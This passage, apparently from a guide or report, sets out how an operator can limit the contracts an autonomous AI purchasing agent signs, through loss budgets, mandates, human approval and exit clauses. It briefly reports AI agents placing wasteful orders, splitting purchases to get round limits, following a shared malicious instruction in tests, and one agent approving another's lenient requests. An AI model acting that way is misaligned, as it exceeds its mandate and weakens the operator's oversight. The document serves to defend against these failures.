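An operator with a complete register can count its live contracts, but Little's law is a useful check on the register. Under this law, the average number of live contracts equals the signing rate multiplied by the average time a contract stays in force. If payment records and outgoing confirmations suggest that the agent signs four contracts a day, and contracts last 90 days on average, about 360 should be live. If the register lists only 300, about 60 may be missing. The signing rate must come from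 a source other than the register, or the check will miss the same contracts.

Wolff also explains *H* = *λG*, an extension of the law that measures money instead of the number of contracts. *G* is the average area under a contract's exit-cost curve, and *H* is the total exit cost outstanding across all contracts, averaged over time. If a contract costs €1,000 to leave on the first day and the cost falls evenly to zero over 90 days, the area is 45,000 euro-days. At four contracts a day (*λ* = 4), the operator has an average of €180,000 in exit costs outstanding.

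### Turning the count into a loss budget

The contracts an agent signed before it developed a fault may be good. If the agent signs four contracts a day and the operator takes ten days to stop the faulty signing, 40 faulty contracts remain. If each costs €1,000 to exit, the loss is €40,000.

The operator can turn this into a limit by deciding how much it is willing to lose to a single fault. Let *D* be the detection delay in days, *C* the exit cost per contract and *B* the loss budget. The agent stays within the budget if

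*λ* × *D* × *C* ≤ *B*.

With a budget of €20,000, this agent is signing too many contracts. The operator could limit it to two contracts a day, halve the detection delay to five days, or accept only contracts that cost at most €500 to leave.

Of the three figures, the detection delay is the hardest to know in advance. If a weekly review always catches the fault and stopping the agent takes up to three more days, the delay is at most ten days. The average would be shorter, but a budget should also cover bad cases. Weekly reviews also miss some faults. An order for too many boxes becomes obvious on delivery, but a bad renewal clause may go unnoticed for a year.

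The formula does not include contract length, so cutting the contracts from 90 days to 45 would halve the number in force but still leave 40 faulty ones after a ten-day delay. Shorter contracts would help only if they were cheaper to leave, as they usually are. If a fault lasted 120 days, the agent would sign 480 faulty 90-day contracts, and about 120 of them would have ended before anyone noticed the fault.

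Length matters more when the operator's circumstances change. If the operator closes the business that the agent was buying for, all 360 contracts become unwanted at once, and ending them at €1,000 each would cost €360,000. If the contracts were half as long, half as many would be in force at once, and ending them at the same €1,000 each would cost half as much.

Letting an agent sign freely and stopping it when losses reach the budget can overshoot the budget, especially when losses take time to appear. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, tested this approach in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents whose company would tolerate a loss of $250,000. When the company saw losses immediately, it lost 1.03 times that limit. When losses showed up only after 50 steps of the 1,000-step simulation, it lost 2.2 times the limit.

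The alternative is to subtract each purchase's likely loss from the budget before the agent makes the purchase. On average, the simulated company could recover 75% of a purchase's value. The program reserved 52% of the value, enough to cover the loss on 95% of purchases, and refused any purchase that would take the total over $250,000. Every run stayed within the limit. But when a price alert led all the agents to try to buy at once, the program allowed only 14% of the attempted buying.

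### How exit cost changes over time

Accountants have a definition that suits the exit-cost column. The AASB's *Application of the recognition and measurement rules*, part of Australia's version of an international accounting standard, defines the least net cost of exiting a contract as the lower of the cost of fulfilling it and the compensation or penalties for not fulfilling it. Staff at the IFRS Foundation, which is responsible for the international standard, recommended that the cost of fulfilling a contract include every cost that relates directly to it.

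An operator also has to allow for what the goods are worth to it. The food company in the packaging example needed 24,000 boxes over two years but had ordered 240,000 at €0.50 each. If it kept the order and resold the 216,000 spare boxes at €0.30 each, it would lose €43,200, plus storage costs. Refusing the order at once would cost only €24,000, so that is the exit cost. If the spare boxes sold for €0.40 each, the loss would fall to €21,600, and keeping the order would be cheaper than refusing it unless storage cost more than €2,400.

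The exit cost of the shop lease depends on whether the tenant gives notice by the end of month 6. These figures assume that the tenant has no further use for the shop and that the landlord does not find a new tenant.

| End of month | Cost to leave if the tenant gives notice in time | Cost to leave if there is no break or the tenant misses the notice date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €78,000 | €204,000 |
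| 6 | €54,000 | €180,000 |
| 12 | €18,000 | €144,000 |
| 24 | Already left | €72,000 |

At the end of month 2, a tenant that uses the break still owes €78,000, made up of ten months' rent (€60,000) and the penalty (€18,000). Without the break, it owes 34 months' rent, or €204,000. The difference is €126,000, which is also what the tenant loses if it gives notice a day late.

If the landlord of the lease without a break clause found a new tenant within six months at the same rent, the loss would fall from €204,000 to €36,000 plus letting costs. Many American states expect a landlord to make a reasonable effort to relet, but English law generally does not, so an operator should not count on reletting.

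For a fixed-price electricity contract like the Stockholm café's, the exit cost depends on the market price as well as the date. Suppose an operator has agreed to buy 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year for three years at €80 per MWh, and must pay the difference between that price and the market price if it leaves.

| Market price per MWh | 2.5 years left | 1.5 years left | 0.5 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
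| €40 | €10,000 | €6,000 | €2,000 |
| €60 | €5,000 | €3,000 | €1,000 |
| €80 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| €100 | −€5,000 | −€3,000 | −€1,000 |

With 2.5 years left and a market price of €60, the operator would pay €20 on each of 250 MWh, or €5,000 before fees. Discounting the later payments at 5% a year reduces this to about €4,700. At a market price of €100, the contract would be worth €5,000 to the operator, but it could collect this only if the terms let it sell the electricity back or transfer the contract. The register should therefore hold the formula and the date of the last market price, because a figure that was right at signing soon goes out of date.

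### The value of waiting

Economists have also studied the value of delaying a commitment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wilderness that nobody could restore after development. If people may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, leaving it alone for now has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. The OECD describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and waiting brings new information.

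Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar idea standard in business economics with their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) explains it with a factory that costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

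Building now gives the firm sales worth $1,100 in today's money, for a profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is

0.5 × (1,500 − 800/1.1) ≈ $386.

So although building now is profitable, waiting is worth $86 more.

Pindyck's $86 is the net of a cost and a benefit. A firm that waited a year and then built regardless of the price would expect a profit of about $272.70, so delay alone costs it $27.30. Being able to cancel after bad news adds about $113.60, which is the figure that corresponds to Arrow and Fisher's idea. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two approaches relate.

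In this example, building at once is better than waiting if the factory costs less than $642 or if the probability of a price rise is above 0.88.

In more general models, the value of a project changes continually and the firm can wait as long as it likes. McDonald and Siegel found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) that, under reasonable assumptions, the firm can do best by waiting until the benefits are twice the cost. Pindyck's formula gives the same threshold for a project whose value varies by 20% a year, when the interest rate and the project's yearly income are both 4%. If the income is 8%, the firm gives up more by waiting and should invest once the benefits reach about 1.4 times the cost.

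The same reasoning applies to a lease. Suppose a retailer can rent the shop at €6,000 a month until a fixed date 36 months from now. Before rent, the shop will earn €10,000 a month if demand is strong and €4,000 if it is weak, with equal probability. A survey due in six months will show which. Ignoring interest, the retailer has three choices:

- **Sign now without a break.** The shop earns €7,000 a month on average, so the expected profit over 36 months is €36,000.
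- **Wait for the survey.** The retailer signs for the remaining 30 months only if demand is strong. It then makes €120,000, so the expected profit is €60,000.
- **Sign now with a break after six months.** The expected profit is €66,000 minus half the break penalty, because the retailer leaves only if demand is weak. This beats waiting if the penalty is less than €12,000.

Signing at once without a break clause is the better of the first two choices if strong demand is more than 75% likely. If strong demand is only 50% likely, signing at once is still better if someone else is more than 40% likely to take the shop during the six months.

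Sometimes no calculation is needed. An airline with stranded passengers needs hotel rooms tonight, and a purchase that the operator can cancel for free is hardly irreversible. Waiting also has no value if the operator will learn nothing useful in the meantime.

An operator that waits before committing to a long contract may learn about faults in the agent as well as changes in the market. It knows least about a version it has just installed, so it has good reason to start that version on short contracts, even if longer ones are a little cheaper. Once the version has a track record, the operator has less reason to pay extra for flexibility.

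### Where the arithmetic fails

An average loss can be small even when a single contract could cause a large one. Suppose an agent signs one lease a year without a break clause, and leaving that lease after two months costs €204,000. For a ten-day detection delay, the formula gives an expected loss of 10/365 of that amount, or about €5,600. This is well within a €40,000 budget, but one bad lease would cost about five times the budget. Calculating the expected loss separately for each type of contract does not solve this, so an operator also needs a cap on any single commitment.

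The formula also fails if the operator uses figures from normal days, because a fault can raise the signing rate, as at Knight Capital, or the size of a contract, as in the packaging order. The operator should instead use the highest signing rate and the largest contract that its controls allow.

Agents that share a model or a source of information can go wrong together. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, each of the 50 agents obeyed its own limit of $50,000 per order, but after a shared price alert they collectively exceeded the company's $250,000 tolerance by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, the factor was 48. The signing rate in the formula must therefore cover all the agents that one fault could affect.

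Mohammadi and Bindschaedler assumed in the simulation that agents would react alike, so they also looked for this behaviour in records of earlier agent tests. In one set, agents working on different tasks came across the same malicious instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same type of outside action.

Closing many contracts at once can raise the exit costs, as when Knight sold its unwanted position at a discount. Suppose each of the 40 faulty purchases is for €4,000 of goods that the operator can normally resell for €3,000, so the exit cost is €1,000 per contract. If the extra supply lowers the resale value to €1,000, the exit cost triples to €3,000 and the total loss rises from €40,000 to €120,000.

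Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a fall of the same size, from 75% recovery to 25%. The program that reserved 52% of each purchase then let losses exceed the company's tolerance in 59% of runs, with no sign of a problem in its records. Raising the reserve during the rush helped only if the program reacted almost immediately. In a rush lasting 50 steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs when the program reacted five steps late, and reacting ten steps late was no better than not reacting.

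## Setting limits on what an agent may sign

An agent can't commit its operator to a contract it is unable to sign, so the operator has to set limits before anything goes wrong. Many company boards already keep a list of decisions that only they may take and leave smaller ones to executives. The US government limits its purchasing officers through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, whose rules on *Multi-year Contracting* generally allow contracts of up to five years.

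An agent's limits belong in its mandate, a record of what it may agree to, up to what amount and until when. Suppose a retailer reviews its purchasing agent every quarter, and the next review is on 31 March. The mandate could contain these rules:

1. The agent may buy stock, consumables and software subscriptions, using contract forms that the company has approved.
2. Every obligation, including the last payment, must end by 31 March.
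3. No contract may cost the company more than €1,000 in total.
4. All outstanding contracts and open offers together may not cost more than €20,000.
5. The agent may sign at most two contracts in any 24 hours.
6. Anything else within the permitted types needs a named manager's approval, and no reply means no.

The figures match the earlier example of a €20,000 loss budget and a ten-day detection delay. Staff can check each rule against the register of commitments. The operator should also tell counterparties about the limits, because counterparties who don't know about them may be able to rely on the agent's apparent authority.

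### Contract types

A list of permitted types is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee everything an agent might propose. Few shopkeepers would think to forbid onion futures, but an agent limited to buying goods for resale could not have agreed to the onion contract. The *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2024) of GBG, a British software company, requires the board to approve any material transaction of a kind new to the group.

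Approved templates make it easy to check whether a contract is within an agent's signing limits. Minnesota State's *Contracts, Procurements, and Supplier Diversity*, the purchasing policy of a group of public colleges, requires a lawyer's advance approval for any contract that departs from its approved templates.

A side letter, a separate letter or e-mail that changes the deal, can get around this rule. An agent might sign the approved form for one month's supply and then promise by e-mail to buy the same amount every month for the rest of the year. UNT System, a Texas university group, counts letters of intent, letter agreements and amendments as contracts. An operator should count any message that makes a promise as a contract. The operator can also state in its forms that nothing outside them is binding, although courts do not always fully enforce such clauses.

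Checks on payments also miss guarantees. A guarantee is a promise to pay someone else's debt if they do not, so it costs nothing when it is signed. PayPoint's *Matters Reserved for the Board* reserves every new guarantee between group companies for the board, whatever the amount. Under Post Office's *Delegated Authorities Matrix* (2025), guarantees and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) generally need approval from the board and consent from the government department that owns the company, but standard indemnities need no extra approval. An agent needs a similar exception because ordinary supply terms often include small indemnities, and the approved forms can provide it.

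### Maximum length

Any commitment an agent makes without a person's approval should end by the agent's next review. At the review, staff examine what the agent has signed and decide whether to keep, change or replace the agent. If the retailer replaces its agent at a review on 31 March, the only contracts still in force will be those a person approved. A 90-day cap on contract length would not achieve this, because a contract signed on 30 March could run until late June.

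Reviews are often late, so the mandate should state that the agent's power to sign lapses if nobody has carried out the review by 31 March.

Companies tend to use much longer limits. GBG's board must approve customer contracts of more than five years, and Sanderson Design Group's *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2024) treats an unusual contract as material if it lasts five years or more. A five-year limit may suit executives who stay in their jobs for years, but Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, changed to a different model within months.

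Automatic renewal can defeat a limit on contract length, because a one-month subscription that renews until someone cancels it has no fixed end. Minnesota State includes renewals in its five-year limit, and Upper Iowa University's *Authorized Signatures Policy* also counts extension periods.

Counting every possible renewal is stricter than necessary. If only the operator can extend a contract, the option to extend creates no obligation until the operator uses it. The operator can leave such options out of the count if it treats each extension as a new contract. A commentary on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, takes a similar view of extensions that contractors earn through good work. It says these should begin only after the government confirms them in writing, and that the government should be able to cancel them for free if it no longer needs the service.

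An agent could comply with a limit on contract length and still order two years' worth of boxes for delivery next week. To prevent this, the operator can forbid the agent from buying more stock than the business expects to use before the next review.

### Amount per contract and total outstanding

An agent's signing limit should apply to the most the operator could have to pay over a contract's whole term. At Wirral University Teaching Hospital, in England, the board approves contracts worth more than £1 million over three years, or over the full term if that is longer. A three-year contract at £30,000 a month therefore needs board approval because it totals £1.08 million, although it costs only £360,000 a year. A person should review any contract that has no maximum. GBG requires board approval for every contract with unlimited liability, and the onion contract would have needed approval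 under the same rule.

An agent can get round a limit on each contract by splitting a purchase. It may do this unintentionally, for example by placing ten orders of €900 because it keeps noticing that something is missing. The operator should therefore limit the combined value of all contracts made with the same counterparty since the last review. Minnesota State similarly requires board approval for amendments that take a contract's total value past $1 million.

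An agent that splits a purchase between several suppliers would pass that test, but the limit on the total would still apply. *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2025), from the British publisher Future plc, requires the board to approve asset deals worth more than £250,000 each, or more than £1 million in total between board meetings. A completed deal still counts towards that total until the board next meets, but a limit on the total outstanding stops counting a contract when it ends. Such a limit controls exit costs well, but an agent could stay within it while spending €1,000 a day on useless stock. An operator that worries about waste should also cap spending per quarter.

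One total should cover all the agents that a single fault could affect. It should also include what the operator owes customers who have paid in advance, such as the holders of Mona's coffee codes.

### Signing rate

Limiting how often an agent may sign restricts how many faulty contracts can accumulate before someone notices. Future and GBG set no such limit for their managers, probably because people negotiate slowly. The operator should count an agent's contracts over any 24-hour period, not by calendar day. Otherwise, an agent limited to two contracts a day could sign two just before midnight and two just after.

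A framework agreement sets terms for later orders. An operator who counts the agreement once and ignores the orders can miss a high signing rate. Minnesota State does not ask its board to approve each order under a master contract the board has already approved. That saves work, but each order should still count towards an agent's rate, because a faulty agent can place orders under a good framework.

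Some businesses, like the airline with stranded passengers, occasionally need to exceed the limit. A manager can raise it for one night, and the old limit returns automatically in the morning.

### When a person must approve

Upper Iowa University decides who must sign a contract by its value and length. A contract goes to the trustees if it lasts more than eight years or is worth more than $100,000. A small operator could use the same method with two levels, the agent and a manager.

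The federal rules add a test based on exit cost. If the government cancels the later years of a multi-year contract, the contractor may recover start-up costs it had planned to spread over the full term. The purchasing officer must set in advance a maximum for this payment, called the cancellation ceiling, and reduce it as the remaining work shrinks.

The regulation gives an example in which start-up costs are 10% of the total price. The government buys 30% of the goods in the first year, 30% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in each of the last two. After the first year, 70% of the work remains, so the ceiling is 70% of the start-up costs, or 7% of the total price. It falls to 4% after the second year, 2% after the third and 1% after the fourth. On a $10 million contract, leaving after the first year would cost at most $700,000.

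Most agencies must notify Congress before signing a contract with a cancellation ceiling above $20 million. In the regulation's example, a contract would have to be worth more than about $286 million to pass that threshold. Under a similar test, an agent could place a €5,000 order that the operator can cancel for €100, but a €2,000 order that can't be cancelled would go to a manager. This test would replace the price limit in the retailer's mandate, and is worth the extra work if many of the agent's orders are cheap to cancel.

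The approver should be a person, or at least not another agent built on the same model. Seymour Cash approved far more of Claudius's lenient requests than it refused. Approval should also cover only the exact terms the approver saw, so that an agent cannot get a draft approved and then sign a different version.

Some operators may need a person to approve every purchase for now. Clemens points out in *Agentic Commerce is Coming* that purchasing rules in US industries such as healthcare and finance assume that a person authorised each transaction. Executives of public companies must also certify their internal controls, and Clemens finds it unclear whether an agent's operating parameters would count as an internal control.

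### Terms that penalise correction

An agent should never accept a term that makes it more expensive to change, pause or replace the agent. Such a term could be a fee for switching models, or a discount that ends when someone pauses automatic ordering.

Suppose a monitor warns that an agent may have a fault. Staff think there is a 10% chance that the fault is real, in which case the agent would lose €30,000 before they finished investigating. Pausing the agent therefore avoids an expected loss of €3,000. If a supply contract charges €5,000 for any interruption, pausing costs more than it saves, so staff have a reason to let the agent run. With ten such contracts, a pause would cost €50,000, which is more than the €30,000 at stake even if staff were certain the fault was real.

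A contract term can make correcting the agent a breach even if it doesn't mention AI. For example, only the agent might be able to meet a duty to answer every message within five minutes, day and night, so pausing the agent would breach the contract. For each type of correction, the operator should check whether making it would leave the operator owing anything the next day that it would not otherwise have owed. The agent may sign only if none would.

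Counterparties can have good reasons to care about changes to the other party. A UK Ministry of Justice contract on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement website, singles out changes to the contractor's business that could seriously harm the service. A supplier might similarly worry that a new agent will order erratically. The operator can agree to notify the supplier after a change and name a person to contact, without accepting a charge.

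The federal rules require the armed forces, NASA and the Coast Guard to preserve, as far as practicable, their ability to end a multi-year contract because of poor performance. An AI agent's operator needs a related freedom, but to drop its own bad software rather than a bad contractor.

The manager who approves purchases should not be able to waive this rule, because the discount would appear in that manager's budget while a delayed correction might harm someone else.

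### Hedges

A hedge is a contract that offsets a risk the operator already has. For example, a fixed-price electricity contract is a hedge for a café that will need electricity whatever it costs. If the contract ends while the café still needs electricity, the risk returns, so a strict limit on contract length can leave the operator less protected.

Suppose a café can choose between the fixed-price contract from the earlier example (100 MWh a year at €80 per MWh for three years) and paying the market price each month with no commitment. The market price is €80 throughout the first year and then changes. If the café closes after that year, the fixed-price contract requires it to compensate the supplier for any fall in the market price on the remaining 200 MWh. The table shows the café's total cost over three years, ignoring fees and any extra charge for fixing the price.

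| Market price from year 2 | Stays open, three-year fixed | Stays open, monthly variable | Closes after year 1, three-year fixed | Closes after year 1, monthly variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | €24,000 | €16,000 | €16,000 | €8,000 |
| €80 | €24,000 | €24,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| €160 | €24,000 | €40,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |

If the café stays open, the fixed contract removes all uncertainty about the cost, while the monthly contract could cost between €16,000 and €40,000. If it closes, the monthly contract is the safe one. A series of one-year fixed contracts would give the same results as the monthly contract here, because the café would have to renew at the new market price. That price can rise quickly. According to The Brussels Times' *Fixed-rate energy contracts become €1,000 more expensive per year* (2026), a fixed electricity contract for an average household in Flanders cost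 €269 a year more in October 2026 than in April.

The operator should therefore send long hedges to a person instead of forbidding them. The approver needs to check four things:

- The operator already has the risk.
- The hedge covers no more than the operator expects to use.
- It ends no later than the need.
- The operator could afford the exit cost if the need ended early.

Mona's three-year electricity contract would pass only if Andon Labs expected to keep the café open for three years. The onion contract would fail because the shop did not sell onions and so had no price risk to offset.

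Having a person approve each hedge may be too slow for an operator with many sites. The boards of Future and GBG approve a general policy on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a market price. A person at the operator could likewise approve a rule that lets its agent fix the price of up to 80% of the electricity for any shop with a signed lease, until that lease ends. These hedges would still comply with the limit on length, because a person would have approved them in advance.

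The British government faced this choice with Bulb, an energy supplier with about 1.6 million customers. Bulb collapsed in November 2021, in a year when wholesale gas prices rose nearly sixfold, and administrators kept it running with public money. According to the National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022), the government followed its spending guidance and chose not to hedge Bulb's energy costs. Utility Week reported that a parliamentary committee found the administrators had spent £329 million more on unhedged energy over six months than customers paid for it. Hedging would not have saved all of that, since prices were already high when Bulb failed.

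The decision partly conflicted with the energy regulator's advice. Wholesale prices then fell unexpectedly, and the law firm Burges Salmon concluded that the decision had reduced the cost to taxpayers. This result does not show that the decision was prudent, because the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* attributes the lower cost to the fall in prices, which nobody could have counted on.

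US federal rules also allow longer contracts for electricity and other utilities. Under *Statutory and delegated authority* (2026), the agency that buys them for the government can sign for up to ten years. SamSearch's *Separate contracts* says officials may agree to a longer term if it gets a better price or if the supplier refuses a shorter one. Both are reasons to make an exception even when the operator is not trying to offset a risk.

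### Leases, stock, subscriptions and hiring

An ordinary shop lease is too long to pass the length test, so a person has to approve it. The agent can still search for premises and negotiate, provided it says in each message that the company has not yet agreed. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco already works roughly this way. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave the agent, Luna, a three-year lease to start with.

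An operator should not use a company board's approval thresholds for leases as an agent's signing limits. Those thresholds cover only the largest decisions, and managers below the board normally have lower limits. Future's board, for example, must approve any lease of five years or more, but a lease of three to five years needs its approval only if the total rent reaches £2 million. A 36-month lease at €2,000 a month would total €72,000, far below that threshold.

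Most stock purchases fit within the rules. The limits on amount and quantity would stop the worst mistakes, such as the order for 240,000 boxes, but would not stop every mistake. KTVU reports that Luna placed large unnecessary orders, and *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A cap low enough to block the tomato order would also block ordinary deliveries, so it is better to accept a few small errors.

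A short limit on contract length can make a subscription more expensive. Suppose a software tool costs €50 a month or €500 a year, and the agent may choose only the monthly plan. Over the three months before the review, the company pays €25 more than it would at the annual rate. By then the manager knows whether anyone uses the tool. If nobody does, the company can cancel after paying €150 instead of €500.

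Agents should not hire anyone by themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. A candidate who accepts a definite offer may have a contract immediately, before anyone at the company has seen it. The agent can prepare a shortlist, but a person should make the offer.

The length rule is also unsuitable for jobs. If every employment contract ended at the agent's next review, people could lose their work because of a software fault. EU countries also have to restrict repeated fixed-term contracts. Andon Labs itself employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay, so replacing Luna need not affect their jobs. Baylor University's *Contract Approval Policy* (2024) requires board approval for contracts that create a relationship of ten years or more, but excludes leases and tenure contracts from this test.

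### What does not carry over from companies and governments

The US government has two protections that a private operator lacks. It can usually end a contract whenever it chooses, under a procedure called termination for convenience, while a company needs a clause that allows this. The Supreme Court also held in *Federal Crop Insurance v Merrill* (1947) that anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority. A company, by contrast, can often be bound by an agent who had only apparent authority.

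Before most federal agencies can sign a long contract, the official in charge must find that the need is reasonably firm and will continue for the whole contract. Agencies must also set aside enough money to cover the cost of cancelling. An operator can make the same check before approving a long contract and hold the same kind of reserve.

Company schedules of signing authority rely on managers who understand what a limit is for and who risk their jobs if they ignore it. A manager who sees that a deal is allowed but plainly unwise will often ask someone. An agent might not ask, so its limits must define exactly what companies leave to common sense, such as whether two orders are really one.

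### What the limits cost

Short contracts can cost more because the supplier has less time to recover its start-up costs. In the federal example, suppose the five-year price is €100,000, including €10,000 of start-up costs, and the first year's price is €30,000, including €3,000 of those costs. A supplier with only a one-year contract might charge the whole €10,000 in the first year, raising that year's price to €37,000. If the same supplier stays for five years, the total need not change. But if the operator changes supplier every year, it pays for five start-ups and the total rises to €140,000.

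Shorter contracts also have to be signed more often. A company with 100 continuing needs signs 100 contracts a year if each lasts 12 months, and 400 if each lasts three months. If the agent makes a mistake in 2% of them, the company signs eight faulty contracts a year instead of two. Each lasts a quarter as long, so an average of two are in force at any time in both cases. But staff have four times as many mistakes to sort out, and the company has more chances to forget a renewal and end up without insurance.

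If contract lengths are tied to the review, many contracts will end on the same day. At two contracts a day, replacing 100 would take 50 days. The operator can review different types of contract in different months, or a manager can approve a batch of renewals at the review. The agent will also have to send more contracts for approval in the last weeks before a review, since few suppliers can deliver and collect payment within days.

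People who have to approve too many contracts stop reading them. If a manager has 30 minutes a day for approvals and a proper check takes ten, the limits should be set so that no more than three contracts a day need the manager's approval. Upper Iowa University reduces the load by not asking for the full set of signatures again when an invoice arrives under a signed contract. An operator can also occasionally add an obviously bad test contract, with no real counterparty, to the queue. If the manager approves it, the operator should send fewer contracts for approval or find someone with more time to read them.

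## Writing exits into the contract

Some useful contracts last longer than any limit an operator would set for its agent, and a manager who approves one may later regret it. An exit is easiest to negotiate before signing, while the counterparty still wants the deal. After a fault, the counterparty already has an enforceable promise and can charge for giving it up.

### Confirmation and cooling-off

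A confirmation clause delays the contract until a named person agrees. The agent can settle the price, quantity and dates, but neither side owes anything until that person confirms in writing. This protects the operator better than an internal approval rule, because a counterparty that has read the clause can't claim it thought the agent's agreement was enough. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting leaves such clauses effective.

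The supplier has to hold its price, and perhaps some capacity, for a customer who may say no. The operator risks losing the goods to a faster buyer.

The parties can also waive the clause by acting as if it weren't there. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), a dairy company and a maker of packaging machinery negotiated terms that were to have no effect until both had signed. Neither signed, but the work went ahead and the dairy paid part of the price. The UK Supreme Court held that they had a binding contract and had waived the requirement to sign. An operator whose warehouse accepts and uses an unconfirmed delivery risks being bound in the same way. The clause is also useless if the agent can send the confirmation itself from the manager's e-mail account.

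Under a cooling-off clause, the contract binds at once, but the operator may cancel within a few days without giving a reason. EU consumers often have this right by law, while companies have to negotiate for it. If an agent signs two faulty purchases a day and the operator takes ten days to stop it, a seven-day cooling-off period lets the operator cancel the last 14 of the 20 contracts. If leaving a contract without the clause costs €1,000, the loss falls from €20,000 to €6,000. With a three-day period, it would be €14,000.

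A sensible supplier will not buy materials until the cancellation period ends, so the operator's right to cancel delays deliveries. If the operator needs the goods sooner, the supplier will want the operator, if it cancels, to cover any money already spent.

### The draft European model terms

A narrower kind of exit lets the operator reject only its agent's unexpected actions. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are preparing model terms for this, so that companies can adopt the Model Law's ideas by agreement before any country enacts it. The 28 May 2026 version is a working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner that the Institute has not yet approved. According to the Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, the project runs until March 2027. The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*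 describes a separate expert group that has been helping to prepare model terms for AI contracting since July 2026, so businesses may eventually have two sets to choose from.

Two companies could put the draft terms in a framework agreement, or an online marketplace could include them in its rules for business users. The terms bind only the parties who agree to them, so if a food company gets out of an order for boxes, the box supplier still has to pay the mill for any cardboard it has ordered.

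The draft contains three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose the food company and its supplier agree that the company's agent may order up to 2,000 boxes a month, but the company limits the agent to 1,200.

- **The contract as the standard.** An action is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract. An order for 10,000 boxes a month qualifies, but one for 1,500 does not.
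- **Reasonable expectations.** An action is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it in that instance, given the type of system and its permitted uses. The order for 10,000 probably qualifies, although the supplier might argue that everyone knows agents sometimes misplace a digit.
- **The user's settings.** An action is unexpected if it departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. Even the order for 1,500 could qualify, although the supplier had no way of knowing about the lower limit.

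The contractual standard is the easiest to prove, and it can also cover unwise orders that look normal. If the agreement limits every order to three months, a 24-month order is an unexpected outcome even if the supplier's other customers often place such orders.

Under the draft's attribution term, the operator normally bears the legal effects of its system's actions, as it does under Article 7 of the Model Law. Four options set out how the operator can avoid those effects when an action is unexpected.

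| Option | Who decides | Notice | Effect of the operator's silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody has to choose; the contract's definition applies | None | The order does not bind the operator |
| B | Both parties, after reviewing the action | The operator must object promptly | The order binds the operator |
| C | The operator may reject or keep an order that meets the definition | Prompt notice of either choice | Unclear |
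| D | The operator may reject an order that meets the definition | Prompt notice of rejection | The order binds the operator |

In this example, the companies chose the contractual definition, and the packaging order of 1 March is for 10,000 boxes a month over 24 months. The company finds the error on 4 March and tells the supplier the same day, before the supplier has spent anything. Under options A, C and D, the company owes nothing for the order. Under option B, the supplier can decline to release the company from the order, and refusing the boxes would then cost the company €24,000 for the supplier's lost profit.

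Now suppose the company does not write until 4 April, when the supplier has bought €6,000 of cardboard that it can't use elsewhere. Under option A the company still owes nothing, and the supplier bears the cost of the cardboard. Under options B and D the company has objected too late, and the supplier's loss is €30,000. The result under option C is hard to predict because it frees the company from the order and separately requires prompt notice, but doesn't state what happens if no notice comes. A court might excuse the company from the €24,000 but make it pay the €6,000 that an earlier notice would have saved.

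Option A looks best for operators, but a supplier could never be sure that an order was firm, and a cautious supplier would telephone to check each one. Option B gives the operator little more than the right to ask, which it already has. Option D is the best starting point because the supplier knows whether the order is firm once the notice period ends. The parties should replace "promptly" with a number of days. A long period would let the operator see how prices moved before deciding whether to reject the order.

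Under Article 8 of the Model Law, an operator can get out of an order only if the supplier knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. None of the options in the draft terms has this requirement, so they can free an operator from orders that Article 8 would leave in force, and suppliers have reason to ask for something in return.

The draft counts giving notices among the actions that an automated system may take, so under option C a faulty agent could confirm its own faulty order. The agreement should require a person to send these notices.

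The draft also lets the parties list the permitted systems in an annex. An operator that replaces a faulty model overnight might then be using an unlisted one. Under the strictest version of the relevant term, the operator would bear the effects of the new system's actions, have to compensate the other side for resulting losses, and lose the right to reject unexpected outcomes. The draft lets the parties avoid this by specifying what permitted systems must be able to do instead of naming them.

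### Break clauses

A break clause is more useful when nothing unexpected has happened and the operator no longer needs the contract. It is common in leases, where the landlord usually charges for it through a higher rent, a penalty or both.

English courts enforce the conditions of a break clause strictly. In *Avocet Industrial Estates v Merol* (2011), a tenant lost its right to leave because it owed about £130 in interest on late rent, which the landlord had never demanded. In *Marks & Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015), the retailer paid a full quarter's rent to meet the conditions of its break clause and left in January. The Supreme Court refused to order a refund for the two months after it left. An operator should therefore ask for a break clause that depends only on giving notice, and for a term that refunds rent paid in advance for the period after it leaves.

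Missing the notice date is the more likely failure, and in the shop lease described earlier it would cost €126,000. Correcting the agent can itself cause a missed notice. If the agent was going to send the notice and the operator halts it a week before the deadline, a person has to know that the notice is due.

### Termination for convenience

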